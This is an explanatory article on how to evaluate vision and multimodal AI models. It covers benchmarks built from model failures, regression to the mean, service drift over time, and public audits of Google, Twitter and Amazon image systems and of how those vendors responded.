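| Model | Average over four attempts | Right at least once in four |
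|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% ± 6.4 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5% ± 6.2 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% ± 6.5 | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% ± 7.0 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% ± 6.7 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% ± 6.8 | 44.2% |

Doubling the standard error gives rough 95 percent intervals of 54 to 80 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46 to 72 percent for GPT-5.5. The gap is three or four questions, too few to establish which model is better at this kind of question. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, ranks first if a model needs to succeed only once in four attempts. The results for particular skills are even less certain. The best score on counting objects was 57 percent, but only 21 questions tested it.

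The difference between generations is much larger. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already available when the students wrote their questions, scored below 40 percent. Santelmo and colleagues conclude that the latest models are significantly more robust. They are probably right, but the benchmark exaggerates the improvement because the students mainly tried to write questions that would defeat two models of the time. A new model that failed just as often in general, but on different questions, would score higher than those two. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many questions people would get right.

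### Failures that disappear on a second run

Building a test collection from a model's failures can make the model appear to improve even when it hasn't changed. Suppose a chat model has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly on each of 100 pictures. On the first run it gets about 20 wrong, and a tester saves those 20 as a collection of pictures the model can't read. On a second run, the model still has an 80 percent chance on each picture, so it gets about 16 of the 20 right, and its score on the collection rises from 0 to about 80 percent.

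Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The first run selected pictures that the model got wrong by chance, and most of those errors did not recur in the second. If the vendor had released an update between the two runs, the tester could easily have credited the update with the 16 correct answers. Rerunning all 100 pictures would have avoided this mistake, because the model would also get about 16 of its 80 earlier successes wrong, leaving the total roughly unchanged.

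If the model instead got the same 20 pictures wrong every time, all 20 would fail again. Many real models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a model always fails on ten of the pictures and has a 10 percent chance of failing on each of the other 90. The first run will produce about 19 failures, nine of them by chance. If the tester keeps only pictures that fail three times in a row, the ten that always fail remain, and the expected number that fail by chance falls to 0.09 (90 × 0.1³).

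*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measures this effect in a benchmark that tests whether written guides, called skills, help AI models do tasks. It selected cases where a model seemed to do worse with the guide than without it, then checked them against trials it had set aside. The apparent loss averaged 56.2 percentage points in the trials used for selection and 9.9 in the others. Most of the loss was therefore due to chance, but not all of it, because the 95 percent interval for the second figure (2.7 to 16.8) excludes zero. A collection of pictures that models got wrong probably also mixes repeatable failures with chance ones, in unknown proportions, unless someone has retested the pictures.

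### HumanSightBench and its five checks

A failure can also be the fault of the question. For HumanSightBench, a benchmark of 2,876 picture questions, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, tried to rule this out before they considered any model's score. A question had to pass five checks:

1. It is clear, for example about whether to count objects that are partly hidden.
2. It has only one correct answer.
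3. The picture alone supports that answer, without specialist knowledge.
4. Three adults, working separately and without seeing any model's answer, all give the correct answer. They have 60 seconds for each question.
5. Nobody can work out the answer from the question without the picture.

The researchers finished these checks before they removed questions that models already answered reliably. The checks address problems that affected other tests. Many CATS4ML submissions would have failed the fourth check, and the fifth responds to models that score well without a picture.

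The researchers gave each of eight models three attempts at every question and reported pass@3, which counts a question as correct if at least one attempt is right. The table shows the overall score and the scores for two of the 21 skills.

| Model | All questions (2,876) | Counting (131) | Recognising shapes (247) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | 27.5% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 63.9% | 22.9% | 84.2% |
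| Seed-Evolving | 58.4% | 26.0% | 79.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.2% | 15.3% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.2% | 13.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2% | 10.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 32.4% | 8.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.0% | 4.6% | 27.9% |

With such a lenient measure, GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6 percent could mean a single-try accuracy anywhere from about 30 percent (1 − 0.7³ = 65.7 percent) to 65.6 percent, depending on how consistent its answers are. The paper does not report single-try accuracy, so a user who asks once can't tell how likely the answer is to be right.

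In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed all three attempts on 461 questions, including 62 percent of the counting questions. Bad luck is a poor explanation for 24 wrong answers to the same question. Some of the errors resemble those on counterfactual images. For example, four leading models misread "cirto" in a comic-book speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts.

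Some of the counting questions may not be easy for people. One asked the models to count the rings that matched the colour of a marked ring. The correct answer was 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. To finish in the permitted 60 seconds, a person would have to count nearly two rings a second while ignoring those of other colours. Su and colleagues wrote that they simplified or removed questions that needed extensive manual counting, so it is odd that this one was kept. The reviewers could also zoom in on the original picture, whereas three of the eight models received resized copies.

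Selection also affects how well people appear to do. If three reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of getting a question right, all three will do so about half the time (0.8³), and the question may pass. New people would probably make some mistakes on the collection, even though every reviewer's answer matched the key. The researchers are right not to report the reviewers' answers as a human score.

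### Error rates, answer keys and rankings

GPT-6 Astra fails on about a third of the benchmark's questions, but this doesn't show how often it would fail on customers' pictures, because the researchers removed an unknown number of questions that models found easy. If GPT-6 Astra could answer all the removed questions, its score on the full set would be about 90 percent if they removed 7,124 from an original 10,000, or 67 percent if they removed 124 from an original 3,000. Even the full set would not be a random sample of customers' pictures. Questions about reading text, shapes and charts make up 71 percent of the benchmark, which might suit an office that scans documents but not a museum labelling photographs. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the scores apply only to the questions they kept and do not estimate how common errors are in everyday use.

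Choosing pictures that a model got wrong also raises the share of pictures with wrong answers in the key. Suppose the key is wrong for ten of 1,000 pictures and a model is right on 95 percent of the other 990. The model will get about 50 of those wrong and disagree with the key on nearly all of the ten, so about one in six of its apparent failures will come from an error in the key. If a better model is right on 99 percent, the share rises to about half. A benchmark built from a strong model's failures therefore needs more careful checking than one built from ordinary pictures.

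The ranking of models can also depend on whose failures the tester collects. Suppose that models A and B each get 80 of 100 pictures right, that each model's results are the same on every run, and that they share ten of their 20 failures. On a test made up of A's 20 failures, A would get none right and B would get ten. A test made up of B's failures would reverse the ranking, although the two models are equally accurate on the original 100 pictures.

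| Collection | Pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Those A got wrong | 20 | 0% | 50% |
| Those B got wrong | 20 | 50% | 0% |
| Those either got wrong | 30 | 33% | 33% |

The two models are equally accurate, but someone who had only the second collection would conclude that B was far better. A collection of both models' failures would treat the two equally, but it would still favor a third model that wasn't used to select the pictures.

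Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Samuel Bowman, who made the case against underclaiming, was a co-author. The team filtered four collections of questions using each of 18 language models in turn. Each time, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and discarded the questions these classifiers usually got right. They then ran all 18 models on the remaining questions.

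On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter used a version of the same model. The filtered sets also contained more questions whose answers people had disagreed about. Phang and colleagues point out that some of the changes in ranking could be noise, because the scores were so close that a few questions could alter a model's rank.

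The same problem affects HumanSightBench, because the paper does not name the models that screened its questions or give the score at which a question was dropped. GPT-5.6 Sol comes sixth, 21 points behind ByteDance's Seed-Evolving. The gap could reflect a real difference in ability, but if GPT-5.6 Sol helped screen the questions and Seed-Evolving did not, part of it would come from the screening. Su and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say the effect on rankings is unknown.

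Filtering out questions that a model can guess has a similar limit. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four possible answers to each. After Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku could often guess, Haiku scored 20.4 percent on the rest, below the 25 percent expected from chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5 percent of them right without seeing the question. HumanSightBench asks for short answers instead of offering options, which leaves less to guess from, but a question that one model can't answer without the picture might still be easy for a model that guesses better.

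### Choosing pictures before any model fails

Researchers can avoid many of these effects by deciding what to test without checking which pictures a model gets wrong. For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) took their tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures, searched the internet for similar ones, and wrote 388 questions on tasks such as matching shadows, following tangled lines and counting blocks. Two experts had to agree on each answer, and no question was kept or dropped because a model failed it.

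Adults scored 94.1 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7 percent over three attempts. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Eighty children took a smaller version of the test, and the three-year-olds got about 40 percent right. Gemini scored slightly higher than they did, but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The Decoder's headline therefore overstates what toddlers can do, as does Chen and colleagues' claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly.

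Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) generated the pictures for the ActiveVision test, described in *An Exam for Active Observers*. They wrote a program for each of 17 tasks, such as tracing a rope through its crossings or counting shapes that match a template. Each program draws a random figure for which the correct answer is known, and an image generator then redraws the figure as a realistic photograph. The test has five pictures for each task, 85 in all.

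The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine of the 85 right, or 10.6 percent, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. The high human score is also a check on the pictures. If the image generator had added or lost a shape while redrawing them, people would have disagreed with the answer key too. The order of the models is uncertain because there are so few pictures. The Wilson interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 6 to 19 percent, and the other five models got between two and seven right.

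These scores also don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks so that nobody could solve them from a single description of the picture, and few customers need to trace a tangled rope. But the team did not select pictures based on any model's errors, so the test did not put any one model at a disadvantage, and a second run should give roughly the same score. The programs can also produce new pictures, so future models can be tested on pictures that were not in their training data.

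The BabyVision scores date from January 2026 and the ActiveVision scores from July. Neither set includes GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show how hard the tasks are for the models available in December.

Even in July, the result depended on whether the models could run programs. Claude Fable 5 got three of the 85 ActiveVision pictures right when it could only look and reason. When it could also write and run programs to analyse the picture, it got 43 right, or 50.6 percent. It did best on tasks that a program could reduce to measuring and comparing shapes, but it sometimes accepted a program's wrong answer that a glance at the picture would have ruled out. Each picture cost $7.63 and took it about 14 minutes, compared with about half a minute for the people.

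## Services in public use: changing answers, repairs and audits

A commercial service can change between tests even when the benchmark's pictures stay the same. Its vendor may replace the model, adjust a threshold or remove a label, sometimes because an outsider published an embarrassing result. Testers can measure how often a service's answers change by sending it the same pictures repeatedly over months. They can also follow up on a public failure to find out what the vendor did about it and how much of the repair an outsider can check.

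### The same pictures, sent for months

In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) measured drift in three labelling services, Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision and Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision, over 11 months. Between April and August 2018, they sent a pilot set of 30 pictures nine times. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they sent two larger sets 22 times each: 1,650 photographs from their group's personal collections and 5,000 from COCO, a public research collection.

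In one service, the top label changed for 16.19 percent of the personal photographs and 5.85 percent of the COCO pictures over the same months. Because the rate can differ this much between sets of pictures, customers who want to know it have to measure it on their own pictures. The paper reports no such changes for the other two services.

When the top label stayed the same, its score typically moved by less than a millionth. The answers either barely changed or jumped, as one would expect if the vendor occasionally replaced the model. Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study, which could break a program that looks for "Dog" and receives "dog".

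Answers differed much more between vendors than over time. All three services returned the same top label for fewer than 5 percent of the pictures in each set, although this comparison counts synonyms such as "dog" and "canine" as different answers.

The paper calls the services A, B and C, but some details identify them. Like Amazon Rekognition, service C has a function called "Detect Labels" and often gives general and specific labels exactly the same score. Service B sorts pictures into Microsoft's 86 categories. Service A, the one whose top labels changed, was therefore almost certainly Google Cloud Vision.

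In a follow-up, *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020) compared one service's first and last answers for all 6,680 pictures. They found changes for 331 (5 percent) and sorted them by hand according to what had happened to the top label. The sample responses are in Google's format.

| Kind of change | Pictures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More general | 78 | "tennis" became "sports" |
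| More specific | 62 | "natural foods" became "granny smith" |
| Different emphasis | 191 | "neighbourhood" became "blue" |

The number of changed labels does not show whether the service improved, because a new label can be better or worse than the old one. "Granny smith" is an improvement if the picture shows that kind of apple, while "blue" may be accurate but is less useful than "neighbourhood".

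Even the top label can mislead testers. In November 2018 the service labelled a photograph "sheep" with a score of 0.962. By March 2019 the top label was "mammal", and "sheep" had dropped to third place, although its score had risen to 0.982. A tester who looked only at the top label would have recorded a new failure. For a picture of an iguana, the top label changed from "reptile" to the more specific "iguania", but the service stopped returning "fauna", so a program that relied on that label to find pictures of animals would have missed this one.

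The percentages in the first paper amount to about 560 pictures, compared with 331 in the second. The second paper may have found fewer because it compared only the first and last answers, and so missed any label that changed and later changed back. The papers may also have counted changes differently. If labels did change back, someone who tests a service only twice, several months apart, will miss some of its drift.

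### Chat models that change under the same name

Drift is harder to detect in a multimodal chat model because an unchanged model may give different answers to the same question. A tester has to ask the question many times on each test date and compare how often each answer appears.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) made this kind of comparison by running the same experiments in early August and late September 2025 on models that read pictures and acted as shopping assistants. The researchers found no significant change in the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash developed a stronger preference for products in the top row. The experiments measured preferences, so they don't show whether Gemini's ability to recognise the products also changed.

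Most of the monitoring has used text. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, the addresses where programs reach a particular model. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next pieces of text, because these can shift even when the visible answer stays the same. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models. Users might expect these models to be more stable, but the company running one can still alter it, for example by compressing it to save money. One company, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but would not discuss details.

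Many services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the answers, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. The method looks for prompts on which two answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can change which one is more likely. It then sends these prompts repeatedly.

Small changes to a model can probably change its answers to some trick images. If a model calls a worn coin "coin" on half of its tries and "button" on the other half, almost any update may change how often it gives each answer. The image is then good for detecting changes but a poor measure of progress, because the model may have changed very little.

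Individual answers can also change while the average score stays the same. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports that Gemini classified seven of 12 mathematics tasks correctly, and again seven when retested seven weeks later, after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. But three answers had changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than the update.

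Recording the model's version helps with changes like this one. It would also have helped with an abrupt change reported in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which followed OpenAI's GPT models on a materials science task for 18 months. Performance shifted substantially in a single day, which the study traced to a change of endpoint on November 20, 2024. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that a service's configuration can change even under a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". To detect that, a tester has to rerun saved inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this with a fixed set of text prompts, and a fixed set of photographs could do the same for a vision service.

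### A thermometer labelled "gun"

In spring 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, tested Google Cloud Vision on pictures of hand-held thermometers. Its article *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that the service returned "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person.

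These pictures differed in more than skin tone, so a second experiment used a single picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. The service again returned "gun", but when the hand had a salmon-coloured overlay, it returned "monocular". Only the hand changed, so this is good evidence that its appearance affected the answer. It is weaker evidence about skin tone specifically, since an overlay can also hide shading and change the contrast with the thermometer. A green overlay would have shown whether any flat colour removed the label "gun".

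Both "gun" and "monocular" were wrong. AlgorithmWatch suggested that most vision systems had been trained on very few images of hand-held thermometers. A service with so few examples could return no label, but Cummaudo and colleagues had found that service A, probably the same one, returned labels even when there was nothing to recognise. For a picture of one white pixel, its labels included "microwave oven" and "sky", with scores between 51 and 95 percent.

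AlgorithmWatch ran the overlay test on April 3, and by April 6 the service no longer returned "gun". Google apologised, and Tracy Frey, a director there, said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" but no evidence of systemic bias, and had adjusted the confidence scores. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral student at Delft University of Technology who tested several other pictures, also thought the case might be an error without a statistical bias.

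The published tests can't settle this disagreement. The service may have mislabelled objects in hands of every skin tone, as Google said, but done so more often for dark ones, as AlgorithmWatch said. Finding out would require error rates for dark and light hands, which Google did not publish. Checking AlgorithmWatch's explanation, that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training pictures, would require those pictures.

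If Google made the repair simply by lowering the scores for "gun", the service may also have become worse at detecting real guns. AlgorithmWatch quotes the researcher Deborah Raji, who noted that the weapon-detection tools used in American schools and supermarkets could easily have similar biases. There, both a false alarm and a missed gun could be dangerous. Removing "gun" from one answer shows only that Google dealt with that picture. AlgorithmWatch's later article *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reported further offensive results from Apple's and Google's image-labelling software.

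### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In an earlier and more notorious failure, Google's Photos app labelled pictures of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Alciné found the labels within a couple of months of the app's release in May 2015. Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem.

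Eight years later, New York Times reporters tested the app's search with 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects. *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports that the search found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. Apple Photos had much the same gap. It returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, such as one of a product called Gorilla Tape.

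The other animals served as a control, showing that the search function worked and that both apps could recognise animals in these pictures. Both could also find lemurs, which are primates but look much less like people. Google Lens, a separate tool for searching the web with a picture, did not name a gorilla but returned similar pictures that also showed gorillas. The underlying software could evidently match pictures of gorillas, so the missing name was not a failure of vision. Google confirmed that it had blocked labels for monkeys and apes because their benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

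The block also makes it impossible to check from the outside whether Google fixed the original error. If someone submitted Alciné's pictures again, the app could not return "gorilla" even if its model still confused the people in them with gorillas. The block reduces the rate of that error to zero, but it also prevents the search from finding any real gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could now distinguish people from other primates but didn't want to risk another mistake. The Times test is consistent with that view, but it is equally consistent with a model that still has the old fault.

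There is a reasonable argument for the block. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported it "at least for a while" because few people need to find a gorilla and the error does serious harm. Mitchell also noted that even extremely rare errors will appear in a service with billions of users. At a rate of one in a million, an app that analyses a billion pictures of people will make this mistake a thousand times.

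A small test can't rule out an error rate as low as one in a million. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below that, a tester would need to try about three million suitable pictures and find no errors. The company could run a test that large, but a newspaper with 44 pictures could not.

Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the model on too few photographs of Black people and had missed the fault because too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Removing the label addressed neither cause. Years later, according to a person who had worked at Google, internal tests of its Nest security camera found that it mistook some Black people for animals. This time, the company rushed to fix the problem before customers had the feature.

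### Twitter's cropped photographs

In September 2020, people on Twitter began testing how the site cropped photographs for previews. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) describes how they posted pictures too large for the preview to see which part it would show. The best-known picture had Barack Obama at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell at the other and a long white space between them. Only one face could fit, and the preview showed McConnell's.

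The software used a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first and gives each part of a picture a score. Twitter then centred the preview on the point with the highest score, so even a tiny difference in scores could decide which face appeared. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.49, the preview showed the first face every time anyone posted that picture.

Twitter explained in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the model before using it and had found no racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published the test. For each comparison, such as white and Black faces, the company had joined two faces in one picture, recorded which scored higher, and repeated this 200 times. Two hundred pairs are too few to reliably detect a modest bias. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a model that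 scored white faces higher 54 percent of the time would probably have passed.

One user ran a more careful test than most, with 92 pairs of faces. On a plain white background, the model favoured Black faces over white ones, the opposite of what the viral pictures suggested.

Twitter then ran a larger study and published the code. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) used photographs of celebrities, with 10,000 random pairs drawn for each comparison. The largest difference was between white women and Black men, where the model chose the women 63.5 percent of the time.

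Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarised the results as differences of 8 percent in favour of women over men and 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people. These are differences from an even split, so they correspond to splits of 58 to 42 and 54 to 46. The margin of error was 1 point, but it applies only to this collection of photographs. The collection included only 213 photographs of white women, which were used repeatedly in different pairs, so the results are less certain for other photographs.

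The viral examples had suggested a much stronger preference for white faces, but they also had an unusual shape. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane copied that shape exactly in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. Each picture was 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with a face at each end. They used standardised portraits and tested 500 pairs for each comparison.

| Comparison | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
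|---|---|---|
| White women chosen over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men chosen over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women chosen over Black men | 63.5% | 90% |

The bias therefore extended beyond the viral picture, but its size depended heavily on the conditions. Prabhu and colleagues found that a small change in a picture's proportions, lighting or background could completely alter the results, and warned that this made it easy to produce any desired result. Yee and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed.

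Yee and colleagues suggested that the model might favour high contrast. Most of their photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and in the 92-pair test on a white background the model had favoured Black faces. They called this explanation speculative and added that it would not excuse the bias.

Users had also complained that the model cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each sex and found at most three per group in which the crop missed the head, usually because the model had picked out a number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues chose 336 full-length photographs of women on red carpets, in front of walls covered in logos, to match the users' examples. Twitter's model produced body-centred crops for 138 of them, or 41 percent. The two results are compatible, since both studies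 point to text and logos as a cause. The 3 percent rate comes from a broader sample of tall celebrity photographs, whereas Prabhu and colleagues chose a kind of picture in which the fault is common.

Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using saliency to crop photographs. They argued that even with a perfectly balanced model, the person posting the picture would not get to choose the crop, so their case did not depend on the exact size of the bias. By May 2021 Twitter's phone apps were showing photographs of standard proportions in full, with an accurate preview before posting. The company concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

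### Rekognition and the 80 percent threshold

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a service Amazon was marketing to police that can compare a face with a database of faces and return those that match. In *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) explains that the ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress. Rekognition falsely matched 28 of them to other people who had been arrested.

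Rekognition falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, or 5.2 percent. It compared each member with 25,000 faces, making about 13.4 million comparisons, so it produced roughly two false matches per million comparisons. The percentage of members falsely matched is more useful to someone who might be searched for, but it depends on the size of the database. If the error rate per comparison stayed the same and errors were independent, a database of 250,000 similar photographs would produce a false match for about 42 percent of the members.

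Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. If the errors had been spread evenly, a difference this large would have occurred by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time. One possible cause is that Rekognition was worse at telling these faces apart. Another is that the arrest photographs included more people who resembled these members. Outsiders could not check the second possibility because the ACLU did not publish its data.

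Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. The ACLU had kept the default, which counts two faces as a match if their similarity score is at least 80 percent. Amazon's *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy* (2018) said that 80 percent suited many general uses but that police should use 99 percent. A day earlier, Amazon had recommended 95 percent. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* pointed out that a 2017 blog post by Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had used 85 percent in a guide to searching arrest photographs.

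A later test supports Amazon's point that the threshold mattered. In 2020 the technology site Comparitech repeated the experiment with four different sets of 25,000 arrest photographs, reported in *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*. Rekognition falsely matched an average of 32 of 530 American politicians and 73 of 1,429 British ones at a threshold of 80 percent, and none at 95 percent. (The site gives the American rate as 13 percent, but 32 of 530 is 6 percent, close to the British rate of 5.) Amazon may have updated its model between the two tests, so the ACLU might not have got the same result at 95 percent in 2018.

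A higher threshold also makes Rekognition miss more real matches. Neither test measured these misses, and Comparitech could not have counted them because it had not put other photographs of the politicians in the database. A slide from the Oregon sheriff's office showed a correct match with a score of 96.03 percent, which a threshold of 99 percent would have hidden.

Whether the ACLU's setting was realistic depends on what police did. In 2019 the Washington County sheriff's office was the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged. The office told reporters that it used no threshold, according to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined*. *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, adds that the system returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores. A search for someone who was not in the database could therefore still produce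 five candidates. Amazon had worked with the office on this system and defended it after the report, then again recommended a 99 percent threshold.

The ACLU's threshold was thus stricter than the practice of the only known police user. But that office treated the results as leads for investigators, who had to identify suspects themselves and could not take enforcement action on a lead alone. The ACLU's test did not include this step, so its false matches do not show how many innocent people the police would have pursued.

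Testing the default threshold of 80 percent was reasonable, because Amazon had chosen it and many customers never change it. The result still holds only for that threshold and a database of that size. The ACLU could have prevented much of the dispute by also reporting the results at 95 and 99 percent, and Amazon could have done so by publishing the number of false and missed matches at each threshold instead of recommending two thresholds in two days.

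### From a public example to a measured rate

The most productive public tests start with paired pictures, have published settings and are followed by a study of how often the result occurs. The thermometer test used a good pair, but did not measure how often the result occurred. The ACLU measured a rate and disclosed its threshold, but did not disclose its photographs. Twitter's case was the most productive because the company released its code and independent researchers tested the same model under different conditions.

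The thermometer test shows how a tester could take the next step. Suppose someone edits 200 photographs of a hand holding a thermometer so that each has a light-skinned and a dark-skinned version, and the service gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| "Gun" for both versions | 30 |
| "Gun" for the dark-skinned version only | 20 |
| "Gun" for the light-skinned version only | 5 |
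| "Gun" for neither version | 145 |

The service mislabels thermometers for both groups, as Google said, but more often for dark-skinned hands (50 of 200, or 25 percent) than for light-skinned hands (35 of 200, or 17.5 percent). To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester needs only the 25 pairs in which the service mislabeled one image but not the other. If skin tone had no effect, the error in each pair would be equally likely to be on either image, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen about four times in 1,000.

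The tester should also save the score for "gun" in every picture, because the two pictures in a pair can get different labels even when their scores are almost identical. A test of this size need not be expensive; the ACLU's cost $12.33.

After a vendor announces a repair, the obvious test is to try the original picture again. Even if the service now gets it right, the repair may have fixed only part of the problem or made the service worse in ways this test doesn't show.

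| Vendor's response | What to test next |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud adjusted its scores for firearms | Photographs of real guns, to see whether the service now misses them |
| Google Photos blocked "gorilla" | Photographs of gorillas and other animals, to see what else the search can't find |
| Twitter showed photographs of standard proportions in full | Very long or wide photographs, which the change did not cover |
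| Amazon recommended a threshold of 99 percent | Searches for people who really are in the database, to count missed matches |

The viral picture of Obama and McConnell was more than five times as tall as it was wide, so Twitter's new rule for standard photographs would not have applied to it. To check the other repairs, a tester also needs new pictures of the kind that caused the original complaint, because a vendor can make one famous photograph work without fixing the underlying fault. In Google's case, only new photographs of thermometers in different hands would show whether the company had fixed that fault.
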